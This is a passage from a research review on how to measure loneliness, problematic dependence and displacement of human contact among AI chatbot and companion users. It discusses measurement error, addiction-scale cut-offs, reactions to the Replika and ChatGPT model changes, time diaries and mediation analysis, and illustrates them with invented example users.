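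The next experiment lasted a week. The analysis covered 314 people who talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only answered the loneliness questions. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also fell over the week, by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and about 1.4 in the group without a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions themselves as caring.

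The scores before each session are a better measure of lasting loneliness, because the previous conversation had ended the day before. These scores averaged 36.6, while the group without a chatbot averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. People seem to have arrived at each session about as lonely as if they had never used the chatbot.

Two further experiments strengthen the evidence for the momentary effect. In one, with 1,381 people, the companion lowered loneliness from 36.3 to 27.5, while the same language model, instructed to be formal and unemotional, lowered it only from 35.8 to 33.7. People rated feeling heard at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the formal version. In the other, researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had influenced the answers. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6, against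 36.9 for those given a chatbot that could do only sums, unit conversions and grammar.

The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the week's results as "momentary reductions". Longer trials with other chatbots have found little lasting benefit. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that two weeks with a supportive chatbot reduced new students' loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which a companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games.

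A short-lived effect can still be worth having, but its effect on the day's average depends on how long it lasts. If a conversation lowers loneliness by 6 points for two of a person's 16 waking hours, it lowers the day's average by 0.75 points. A study that sends its questionnaire right after each conversation would record the full 6-point drop.

### When a change in score is more than noise

The *smallest change that matters* is the smallest difference in score that people themselves notice and care about. Researchers usually estimate it by asking participants at follow-up whether they feel better, then averaging the change in score among those who say "a little better". Common thresholds are 5 points on the PHQ-9, 4 on the GAD-7 and 10 on the WHO-5. Loneliness scales have no agreed threshold, so researchers often use half a standard deviation, which would be 5 points on the 20-item UCLA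 scale.

One person's score can easily move that much by chance. With an SD of 10 and a test-retest reliability of 0.83, the calculation goes as follows:

- The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − reliability), or 10 × √0.17, which is 4.1 points.
- A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points.
- About 95% of purely random changes will fall within 1.96 × 5.8, or 11.4 points, in either direction.

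If Owen's loneliness score drops from 52 to 45, the change is larger than the 5 points that might matter to him, but it is well within measurement error. Labelling people as "improved" or "harmed" by a 5-point rule is therefore unreliable. In a group of 400 people whose loneliness had not changed, about 78 would appear to improve by 5 points or more, and another 78 would appear to worsen by as much.

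The average change across those 400 people is far more precise, because individual errors largely cancel out. If real differences between people raise the SD of the changes from 5.8 to 8 points, the average change has a margin of error of 1.96 × 8 ÷ √400, or about 0.8 points. In a trial with 400 people in each group, the difference between the groups' average changes has a margin of about 1.1 points. Such a trial would usually detect a true effect of 2 points, even though nobody could identify which participants had benefited.

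The 3-item form is even coarser, with only seven possible scores, from 3 to 9. In the Guangzhou study of older people, scores had an SD of about 1.7. With a reliability of 0.80, measurement error alone could shift a person's score by up to about 2.1 points, so the score would have to change by at least 3 points to indicate a real change.

Measurement error also makes people recruited for their high scores seem to recover. If the population averages 40 and a study admits only people who score 60, those people will average about 57 the next time, even without help. A comparison group corrects for this, as does a second baseline measurement that isn't used to select participants.

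### When "someone" might be a chatbot

These scales were designed on the assumption that companionship comes from people. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 145 Replika users in which 88% described the chatbot as their partner. Some of them might well count it when asked whether they lack companionship, or whether there is always someone they can talk to about everyday problems. Items that mention friends or people make this less likely but don't rule it out.

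If the chatbot has eased the feeling of loneliness, a lower score is correct. The score is misleading if researchers read it as evidence of better human relationships, or if starting to use a chatbot changes what a question means to someone. If half of a group of users begin to count the chatbot as companionship and move one step down on the companionship item of the 3-item scale, the group's average falls by 0.5 points, or about 0.3 SD, without any change in their lives with other people. De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of expected with actual feelings is similarly ambiguous, because it combined feeling lonely with feeling connected and did not specify connected to whom.

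Rewriting the standard items would make scores impossible to compare with earlier studies and population norms, so it is safer to keep them as they are and then ask whether the person was thinking of people, a chatbot or both. Researchers can add a pair of matching questions, such as "How often do you lack companionship from other people?" and "How often does a chatbot give you a sense of companionship?" They should first test the wording by asking a few users to explain their answers aloud. In a large study, researchers could tell a random half of participants to count only people, and the difference between the two halves would show how much counting chatbots changes the scores.

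### A core set and a schedule

For most studies of chatbot users, the 6-item De Jong Gierveld scale is the best main measure of lasting loneliness, because of its record across ages and over time. The 3-item UCLA scale allows comparison with large surveys, and one direct question about loneliness covers what the indirect items miss. With the Lubben scale, WHO-5, PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the set comes to 37 questions, not counting those about chatbots or the separate scale needed to measure dependence.

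| Time | Measures |
|---|---|
| Start | All 37 questions and the chatbot questions |
| Two weeks later | The three loneliness measures again, to estimate reliability in this group |
| Every three months | The three loneliness measures, WHO-5 and the chatbot questions |
| Every six months | The full set |
| One week at the start and one each year | A question about loneliness right now, at five random times a day |

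Researchers should send the three-monthly questionnaires by text or email at times unrelated to chatbot use, and include a question about when the person last talked to a chatbot. During the weeks of momentary questions, they can match each answer to the device record and see how quickly any relief wears off.

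## Telling dependence from heavy use

Loneliness and mood questionnaires cannot show whether someone has lost control of their chatbot use. Researchers have written separate scales for that, mostly by adapting psychiatric criteria for addiction. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven of these scales, each supported by only a few studies.

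### How addiction criteria became questionnaire items

The criteria for dependence were first used for alcohol and drugs. Psychologists later applied them to video games, the internet and smartphones, and then to chatbots. *Preoccupation* means thinking about the activity while doing other things. *Withdrawal* is discomfort when the activity is unavailable, and *tolerance* is needing more of it for the same satisfaction. *Loss of control* covers doing the activity more than intended and failing to cut down. *Conflict* is harm to work, sleep, relationships or other interests, and *mood regulation* is using the activity to relieve bad feelings.

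In 2024, Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which turns these criteria into eleven statements. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals run from 11 to 44.

| Criterion | Statement, in paraphrase | A harmless reason to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Thoughts about the chatbot stay in my mind | An absorbing project that involves it |
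| Loss of control | I often open it without meaning to | Habit, as with email |
| Loss of control | I have tried to use it less and failed | A job that requires it |
| Tolerance | I spend more and more time with it | Learning what it can do |
| Withdrawal | I feel anxious or irritable when I can't use it | A deadline that depends on it |
| Conflict | I have lost interest in things I used to enjoy | A new hobby replacing an old one |
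| Conflict | It makes me put off necessary tasks | Ordinary procrastination |
| Conflict | I give it too much time despite problems | Guilt about a normal habit |
| Conflict | I lose sleep through using it too much | Insomnia that came first |
| Conflict | I hide how much I use it | Embarrassment, or an employer's ban |
| Mood regulation | I turn to it when I feel helpless or anxious | Sensible coping |

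Yu and colleagues tested the scale on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The items correlated well with one another, and people scored similarly when they answered again. People who used ChatGPT for longer scored higher, as did those who were more depressed. A Turkish version, tested on 391 adults, kept all eleven items. These results show that the scale measures something consistently. To show that high scorers have lost control, researchers would have to compare scores with clinical interviews or observed behaviour.

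Most people score very low. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports that the median in Yu's sample was 13, two points above the minimum, and that the 80th percentile was 21. Someone who answers "disagree" rather than "strongly disagree" to every statement scores 22, so a cut-off at the top fifth would flag a person who denied every symptom.

Some scales set cut-offs by comparing respondents with each other. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* classes the top quarter of scorers as "high", although it presents the scale as a screening aid, not a diagnosis. That rule would class a quarter of any group as "high", however few of them had a problem.

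Even a validated cut-off would produce many false alarms if dependence is uncommon. If 30 of 1,000 users are dependent, a scale that detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 24 dependent users and 97 others. Only about a fifth of those flagged would be dependent.

### Scales for reliance, companions and attachment

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items on turning to chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, gave it to 395 adults in China and treated high scores as a sign of reliance, which might be harmless. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, which tests a Spanish version, says the scale covers excessive trust, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without a chatbot, but has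 no clinical cut-off. Despite the scale's name, it is safer to treat it as a measure of reliance than of dependence.

A scale designed for companion users comes closer to measuring dependence. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, used its six items to survey 666 adults in China. Three items concern behaviour: difficulty cutting down, distress without access, and continued use despite harm. The others cover feeling understood by the companion, needing it for emotional stability, and preferring it to talking with people. The researchers do not claim a clinical threshold for the scale.

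Someone could feel understood by a companion without depending on it. The dependence item about feeling understood also overlaps with the study's measure of how humanlike the companion seemed, which included its apparent understanding. This overlap may explain part of the reported link between seeing a companion as humanlike and depending on it. Future studies should therefore score the three behavioural items separately.

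Attachment scales come from research on human relationships. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it for comfort, draw confidence from it to explore the world, and become distressed when separated from it. The EHARS, a scale described by Neuroscience News, measures anxiety and avoidance towards AI, both seen in human attachment. Its developers do not take their results as proof that people form genuine attachments to AI.

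Researchers disagree about whether such attachments exist. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that companion users show all four features, though it calls the evidence that they draw confidence from the companion the most tentative. Either way, attachment alone is a poor measure of dependence, because people are attached to friends and pets without harm. Attachment and dependence may still be related. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

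### The argument over addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, compare concern about chatbot addiction with earlier moral panics over new technology. They found at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on substance use disorders. The criteria also fit ordinary enthusiasm. A keen gardener who thinks about the garden at work, spends more time on it each spring and feels calmer afterwards would score for preoccupation, tolerance and mood regulation. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues would call chatbot use addictive only with convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and functional impairment.

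*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that reaches a similar conclusion. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They separate seeking reassurance from problematic use, much as the definitions of reliance and dependence do.

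The review covers a small, incomplete set of studies, and the selection had to be reconstructed because the original search records were lost. It is stronger evidence that researchers have measured addiction poorly than that nobody is addicted.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, found the same confusion over terms. The 37 studies it mapped used overlapping labels for three different subjects: compulsive use, handing over too much thinking to AI, and emotional dependence. One study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Most of the studies were single surveys, and more than half recruited college or university students, so they provide little evidence about older or severely ill users.

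Treuer and Incze (2026) defend the addiction framework in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, arguing that it helps to explain how intensive chatbot use might destabilise people vulnerable to psychosis. The paper is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, so it proposes a mechanism but does not show how often this happens.

Researchers can measure impaired control and harm without settling whether either amounts to addiction. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* includes separate items on loss of control and failed attempts to cut down. Reporting these items separately answers much of the critics' objection, but adding them to items about time and enthusiasm makes the total ambiguous again. People may also misjudge the cause of their difficulties, for example by blaming a chatbot for sleeplessness that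 began before they used it.

### Motives and problems a year apart

Suh and colleagues tested whether people's reasons for using AI predict later problems. They began with 149 US adults who completed a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. In one group, 89 people used an assigned chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. At the end, everyone rated four motives for using AI: escaping stress, social connection, entertainment, and practical help such as finding information.

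A year later, 114 of them answered a survey about problematic use, how often they used AI and what they used it for. The problematic-use measure averaged nine of Yu's eleven items and a new one about becoming absorbed into a score from 1 to 5. It left out the items on anxiety without access and failed attempts to cut down because a separate dependence scale in the same survey measured similar things.

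All four motives predicted later problematic use. People who were one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored 0.37 points higher on problematic use a year later, after adjustment for age, education and earlier mental health. The sample was too small to show which motive mattered most. Older participants reported more problems, and age was the only personal characteristic tested that had a clear association. Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use, although people who were lonelier at follow-up reported more of it.

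Emotional purpose, meaning use of AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, correlated more strongly with problematic use (0.69) than frequency of use did (0.44). Suh and colleagues estimated that emotional purpose accounted for about 60% of the association between motivation and problematic use, and frequency for 18%. Emotional purpose accounted for more than frequency even among people with strong practical motives. The percentages are unstable in a sample this small, and the researchers use them only to rank the explanations.

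Several limits affect what the result means for vulnerable users:

- **Few people had serious problems.** The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3. Seven out of 114 is 6%, but with a sample this size the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 12%. The results mainly describe differences among people with few problems.
- **Higher-risk people were more likely to leave.** The 35 who did not return were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed.
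- **The timing is incomplete.** The researchers measured problematic use and emotional purpose only at follow-up. Some participants may already have had problems in 2024, and the study could not observe anyone drifting from practical to emotional use.
- **The questions overlap.** Managing feelings resembles the item about relieving helplessness or anxiety. The result held when the researchers removed that item, so this overlap does not explain it entirely.
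- **The frequency measure was crude.** Its highest answer was "multiple times per day", which would put Owen's three-hour sessions in the same category as two quick questions about recipes. A record of minutes might have explained more.

The study supports asking people why they use a chatbot, but it does not show that the amount of use is unimportant. It also leaves open whether five weeks of assigned emotional use had lasting effects. A year later, the two groups did not differ clearly in problematic use, but with 69 and 45 people remaining, the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 0.6 SD.

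The separate dependence scale, which runs from 5 to 20, included the two signs missing from the main measure. Its average rose slightly over about 14 months, from 6.0 to 6.9, and most people still scored near the bottom.

### Signs in behaviour

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums in which people described their own addictive chatbot use. In *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, Petrova (2026) reports that users described trying and failing to quit, feeling distressed without access, and returning to apps they had deleted. These accounts can help researchers decide what to ask, but they miss people who had the same difficulties without thinking of them as addiction.

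Researchers can ask everyone about the same events without using the word "addiction". To measure failed attempts to cut down, they should first ask whether the person has tried in the past three months, then how many times and how long each attempt lasted. These questions miss people whose use is out of control but who have never tried to cut down. Asking whether they stay much longer than they intended would catch some of them. Device records can add evidence, for example by showing that someone deleted an app and reinstalled it the next day.

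Researchers should also ask about sleep and duties in terms of events that people can count, such as the number of nights in the past two weeks when a conversation delayed sleep by at least an hour, or the number of shifts or classes missed because the person kept talking. Owen's messages at noon, hours after his bedtime, would support his answer. But late messages alone would not show that the chatbot delayed sleep, because the sleeplessness may have come first, so researchers should also compare the same person's sleep on nights with and without the chatbot.

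Chat logs can provide some of this information at scale, although they seldom show a missed work shift. Researchers need to measure contact with friends and family separately, because a person may keep up with every duty while seeing fewer people.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies have created natural experiments by changing their apps for many users at a time those users did not choose. The first began in February 2023, when an Italian regulator acted against Replika over risks to minors. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay from the app worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that had taken part in sexual roleplay began replying bluntly that they wanted to change the subject. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let users who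 had joined before February restore the earlier version.

The second came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a change it had announced in advance. Many users found the new model colder. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found users grieving for companions they no longer recognised and trying to recreate them on the new model.

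De Freitas and his colleagues compared posts from the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they classified 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums by tone, emotion, and mentions of loss or mental health. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

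Such mentions were much rarer among all Replika posts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which mental-health posts rose fivefold after the update, from 0.13% to 0.65%, which is still only about one post in 150.

The timing is good evidence that the updates changed what people posted. We can't tell from it how many users became distressed, because the researchers counted posts and upset people may post more. If the users who wrote the 13% of Replika posts that were negative had each posted four times as much, while everyone else posted as before, the negative share would have risen to 37% with no increase in the number of unhappy users. The posts also include no clinical assessments and, as is usual with forum samples, overrepresent strongly attached users.

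A survey of Replika users helps to separate a sense of loss from annoyance at a worse product. Users imagined losing their companion, a pet, and favourite products such as an app or a car. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that they expected to mourn the companion more than any of the products but less than the pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about the companion. However, these were active users imagining a loss, and people often mispredict their feelings.

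Grief explains much of the distress in these reactions better than withdrawal does, because most users could still talk to Replika or ChatGPT for as long as they liked. They had lost a particular personality or, in Replika's case, a particular kind of intimacy. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the Replika response as withdrawal-like. Some Replika users may also have missed the roleplay itself, which would be closer to withdrawal.

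In principle, grief is for one particular companion and may continue even when another chatbot is available. Withdrawal follows an interruption in use, even a short one, and should ease when use resumes. The Character.AI outage described earlier is therefore a better test of withdrawal than either update. After an interruption, researchers should ask what the person missed, whether another chatbot helped, and whether the same feelings occur every time they go without chatbots. A permanent shutdown can cause grief and withdrawal at once, and *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had built in a deliberate ending to help users through a shutdown.

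Grieving the loss of an AI companion does not show that someone was dependent on it. A widow may grieve deeply for her husband without having neglected the rest of her life for him, and a user can feel sad for weeks after losing a companion and still go to work. Whether or not it counts as dependence, severe grief deserves help, and developers should consider it when planning an update.

### A rule for classifying users

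The definitions at the start of the report can be turned into a three-step rule:

1. **Heavy use.** Average the person's daily minutes over four weeks, using a device record if possible. Use is heavy above a threshold that the researchers set in advance, here two hours.
2. **Reliance.** Ask on how many days in the past month the person turned to the chatbot for support, company or decisions. Eight or more days counts as reliance.
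3. **Dependence.** Ask reliant users about impaired control, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and neglect of other parts of life. A sign counts if they can describe at least two occasions in the past three months and the chatbot plausibly contributed. One sign is enough, but researchers should report how many each person has.

Heavy use is a separate label from dependence, so a dependent user may not be a heavy user. Chen and colleagues note that people who use a chatbot a similar amount may do so for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central part of managing their emotions. Grief after an update counts as distress at the chatbot being unavailable only if the person also reacts badly to ordinary interruptions.

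The following three people are invented. Their totals on Yu's scale assume that they answered all eleven items.

| | Marta, 34 | George, 71 | Priya, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 5 hours, for translation work | 40 minutes, in the evening | 50 minutes, before class |
| Support, company or decisions | Almost never | Every day | Most days |
| Impaired control | None | None | Quit three times and returned within a day |
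| Without access | Irritated about deadlines | Rings his daughter | Slightly bored |
| Neglect | None | None | Missed six classes while talking |
| After an update | Adjusted her settings | Sad for three weeks, kept up his routine | Barely noticed |
| Total on Yu's scale | 21 | 17 | 21 |
| Classification | Heavy | Reliant | Dependent, with two signs |

Marta and Priya have the same total score for different reasons. Marta's points come mostly from thinking about the chatbot, opening it out of habit, spending more time on it and being irritated when it fails. Priya's come from failing to cut down, putting off tasks, continuing despite problems and using it to relieve anxiety. A cut-off on the total score would put them in the same group, while a limit on minutes would flag Marta but not Priya. Owen would be both a heavy user and a dependent one.

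Nobody has validated these thresholds, so researchers should check whether their findings hold under a stricter version that requires two signs of dependence. If the service has never failed and the person has never tried to go without it, researchers should record the person's reaction to being without it as unknown and ask again at the next contact.

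## Measuring whether chatbots displace human contact

Even a user with no sign of dependence may be losing touch with other people. According to the *displacement hypothesis*, the time and attention people give a chatbot take away from their contact with others, which harms their wellbeing.

Chatbot use may replace time with other people, or it may replace time people would have spent watching television or scrolling alone. It may also help people reconnect, for example by letting a shy person rehearse an awkward phone call. These effects could differ between users, so an average effect near zero may mean that some people lost contact while others gained it.

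### From the early internet to social media

The argument that technology displaces human contact predates chatbots. For *Internet paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. People used the internet heavily to communicate, but those who used it more talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed.

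*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) followed 208 people from the wider group of new internet users recruited in 1995 and 1996, and found that the earlier harm had faded after three years. In a newer sample of 406 people who had bought a computer or television, internet use was generally associated with more social involvement and better wellbeing. But introverts and people with little social support did worse the more they used it. If chatbots follow the same pattern, the average user could benefit while the loneliest become worse off.

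Social media revived the displacement hypothesis, but *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) found very little direct or causal evidence for it. Jeffrey Hall plotted government time-use surveys from the US, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021 (University of Kansas, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says*, 2022). Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and the decline began well before social media. Hall thinks that work and commuting compete with face-to-face time, and that social media mostly takes time from television, work and chores. *Disconnection More Problematic for Adolescent Self Esteem than Heavy Social Media Use* found that adolescents' time on social media indirectly supported their self-esteem through time spent socialising.

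This record may not carry over to chatbots. A new medium tends to displace activities that serve the same purpose, as television displaced cinema, comics and radio. Most time on social media is spent browsing, whereas a chatbot that listens and replies does something closer to what a friend does. A chatbot can also replace contact that people don't usually think of as social. In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks had more contact in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

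### Less contact than otherwise

To show that a chatbot displaces human contact, researchers need to estimate how much contact its users would have had without it. Someone who has moved to a new city and started working nights, for example, might see less and less of their friends whether or not they use a chatbot. The estimate can come from similar people who don't use a chatbot, from the same person at other times, or from people randomly assigned to pause their use.

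Researchers also have to decide over what period to look for displacement. A conversation with a chatbot could replace a phone call the same evening, or friends could stop ringing after a year of unanswered messages. Hall, Kearney and Xing tested whether social media displaces contact over both short and long periods. In a panel of 2,774 American adults, those who had adopted social media by 2009 had less direct contact with people in 2011. However, adoption had no link with contact in 2009 or 2010, so Hall and colleagues suspected that the 2011 result was due to chance. They also questioned 116 people five times a day for five days and found that social media use did not predict less face-to-face contact later.

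### Tools for recording contact

A *time diary* is a person's record of how they spent a whole day. Hall, Johnson and Ross used one in *Where Does the Time Go?* to learn what people did when they gave up social media. They randomly assigned participants to carry on as usual or to abstain for one, two, three or four weeks. At the end of each day, participants divided 16 waking hours among 19 activities. The final analysis covered 135 people, who averaged 72 minutes of social media a day when using it.

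While abstaining from social media, people spent more time browsing the internet, working, doing housework and looking after children, but no more time with close friends or family. About two thirds of those who commented on socialising said they had communicated more with others. The diaries did not show this, partly because they did not separate different kinds of socialising. The researchers also dropped 31 people who had failed to abstain, which weakens the comparison because they may differ from those who succeeded.

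A diary of chatbot use should cover all 24 hours, since a 16-hour diary would miss sleep lost at night. It should also record who else was present and allow two activities at once, so that a woman who types to a chatbot while sitting beside her husband can record both.

*Brief prompts* during the day ask what the person has been doing in the past hour or two, and with whom. They rely less on memory than a diary does and show which activity came first. But five weekdays of prompts would miss Owen's Sunday call from his sister, so each round should last at least a full week.

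To compile a *confidant list*, researchers ask people to name everyone with whom they have discussed important personal matters over a period such as the past three months. They repeat the question later and compare the names. The Lubben scale only counts contacts, so someone who kept three confidants and someone who replaced all three would get the same score. When a name disappears, the researcher should ask why, because people also lose confidants through quarrels, moves and deaths. Respondents may learn that each name brings more questions and list fewer next time, which would look like a shrinking network. A comparison group that answers the same questions helps with both problems.

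*Phone records* give the time and length of calls and messages without their content. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) used language models to fill in eight loneliness items from students' daily phone records. For studying displacement, the records themselves are more useful than predicted loneliness. If Owen misses eight of every ten calls that arrive while he is talking to the chatbot, but only three of every ten at other times, displacement becomes more plausible, although he may also open the chatbot on days when he wants to avoid people. Phone records miss face-to-face contact and often miss calls made through messaging apps.

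*Reports from family* can reveal a change the user has not noticed. Owen's sister could say how often they speak and whether he seems distracted. But she sees only her own relationship with him, and may blame the chatbot for a distance that has other causes. Users who have lost touch with everyone have nobody to nominate, so these reports miss some of the most isolated people. Researchers also need consent from both the user and the relative.

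### Separating displaced time from added time

Suppose 500 users of a companion app keep 24-hour diaries for two weeks, and researchers ask a random half to stop using chatbots. The invented figures below are average minutes per day.

| Activity | Chatbot as usual | Chatbot paused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 90 | 0 | +90 |
| With other people in person | 120 | 138 | −18 |
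| Calls and messages with people | 30 | 37 | −7 |
| Television, games and browsing | 210 | 245 | −35 |
| Work, study and chores | 480 | 485 | −5 |
| Sleep | 420 | 440 | −20 |
| Everything else | 90 | 95 | −5 |

Of the 90 minutes spent with the chatbot, 25 (28%) displaced human contact. The other 65 came from sleep, screens and other activities, so they added to the total time people spent in conversation with humans or the chatbot.

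A survey comparing chatbot users with non-users would give a larger estimate of displacement than a study in which users pause their chatbot use. If people who never use chatbots average 210 minutes of human contact a day, users average 60 minutes less. But users who pause regain only 25 of those minutes. The other 35 probably reflect differences unrelated to current chatbot use, such as living alone.

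If people's average daily contact has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, an estimated loss of 25 minutes a day from 500 diaries has a margin of error of about 18 minutes. That average could also come from a fifth of users each losing about two hours a day while everyone else loses nothing, so researchers should report how the losses are spread across users.

A pause may also fail to reverse the changes that came with starting to use the chatbot, a point Hall, Johnson and Ross make about social media. Friends who stopped phoning a year ago are unlikely to start again within two weeks, so a study with a short pause could underestimate the contact a user has lost.

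### Hours and confidants

Owen might spend ten hours a week talking with people, nine with colleagues at work and one on the phone with his sister. Losing the call would reduce his contact by only 10%, but his sister may be the only person he confides in. A study that counted hours would treat losing the call as a smaller loss than missing two shifts of small talk.

Research on relationships gives a reason to count chatbot and human contact separately. Smith and colleagues describe close relationships as ones in which people influence each other strongly, often, over a long time and across many activities. A chatbot has few if any needs, so its user misses the benefits of supporting somebody and sacrificing for them. Brief contact still matters, and Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which even minimal exchanges improved people's mood and sense of belonging.

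Time diaries would not show the importance of confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend, because it can take only five minutes. In Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* (2025), 32% of 353 Americans said that in the past 30 days they had confided something to an AI that they had not told the people close to them. The small sample gives a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. Some of those people might otherwise have told nobody, in which case the AI did not displace human contact. Asking "Whom would you have told?" would help to separate the two cases, although people can only guess.

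### Companionship and small networks on Character.AI

A Stanford team has produced the most relevant surveys of companion users. Kraut, who wrote the early internet studies, is a co-author. The first survey appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes it. The researchers recruited 1,131 Character.AI users through Prolific, 244 of whom donated their chat transcripts. They asked participants about their motives, how intensively they used the chatbot, how willing they were to share sensitive information, and how many friends and relatives they felt able to talk to about personal matters.

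Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly over half described them in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated chat sessions centred on emotional and social support. Asking users only for their main reason would therefore have missed most companionship use.

More intense chatbot use initially appeared to go with better wellbeing, but this depended on the kind of user. People who were proud of their use or found it meaningful tended to score well on wellbeing. Among people with small offline networks, intense use went with poor wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was the main motive. People who were more willing to disclose sensitive information also had lower wellbeing. The intensity scale includes daily minutes of use, pride in using chatbots, and regret at the thought of losing them.

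The researchers suspect a vicious circle in which people with few contacts turn to a companion and then see even less of others. A single survey cannot confirm this, because unhappy people with few friends may simply be the most likely to use a companion intensely and tell it their troubles. In Chen and colleagues' Guangzhou survey, by contrast, users were less lonely than non-users, and the gap was largest among older people with few human ties. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but the size of people's social networks did.

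### The same platform a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Most of the others had left the survey platform Prolific, and heavier users were less likely to return, though the statistical models correct for dropout. Among those questioned again, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their engagement as zero.

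People who used chatbots more intensely at the start reported more intense use, more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later. At follow-up, people whose intensity of use was 1 SD higher spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. The difference was 0.14 SD for companionship use and 0.15 SD for self-disclosure. People who spent 1 SD more time with others in person had about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing, after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier.

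Multiplying the two paths gives the *indirect effect*, the part of the link between intensity and wellbeing that runs through human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

If the effect is causal, someone whose intensity is 1 SD higher would have wellbeing 0.024 SD lower because of lost contact. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Starting from baseline intensity adds a third path, with a coefficient of 0.42, which shrinks the effect on wellbeing a year later to about −0.01 SD.

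Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that lower in-person contact explained less than a third of the association with wellbeing, although they conclude that it was the main explanation. The total association was about −0.084, of which the direct path, which does not run through contact, made up −0.06 and contact accounted for 28%. The direct path was not statistically significant, but its plausible range ran from −0.13 to 0.01, so it could easily be larger than the path through contact. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the direct path was −0.11 and significant, and contact explained about a sixth of the association.

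The true effect through human contact could be larger than estimated. Participants reported their daily time with people on a single question with six options, the highest being "more than 3 hours", and random error in such answers weakens associations. But the wellbeing score included questions about loneliness, belonging and social support, so some of its link with human contact may come from this overlap.

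### The limits of mediation analysis

*Mediation analysis* splits an association into direct and indirect parts. The result describes cause and effect only if each path does. The evidence that chatbot engagement affects human contact is weak here because Zhang and colleagues measured both at follow-up and did not ask about contact at baseline. The correlation of −0.17 could arise because engagement reduces contact or because a lack of contact increases engagement.

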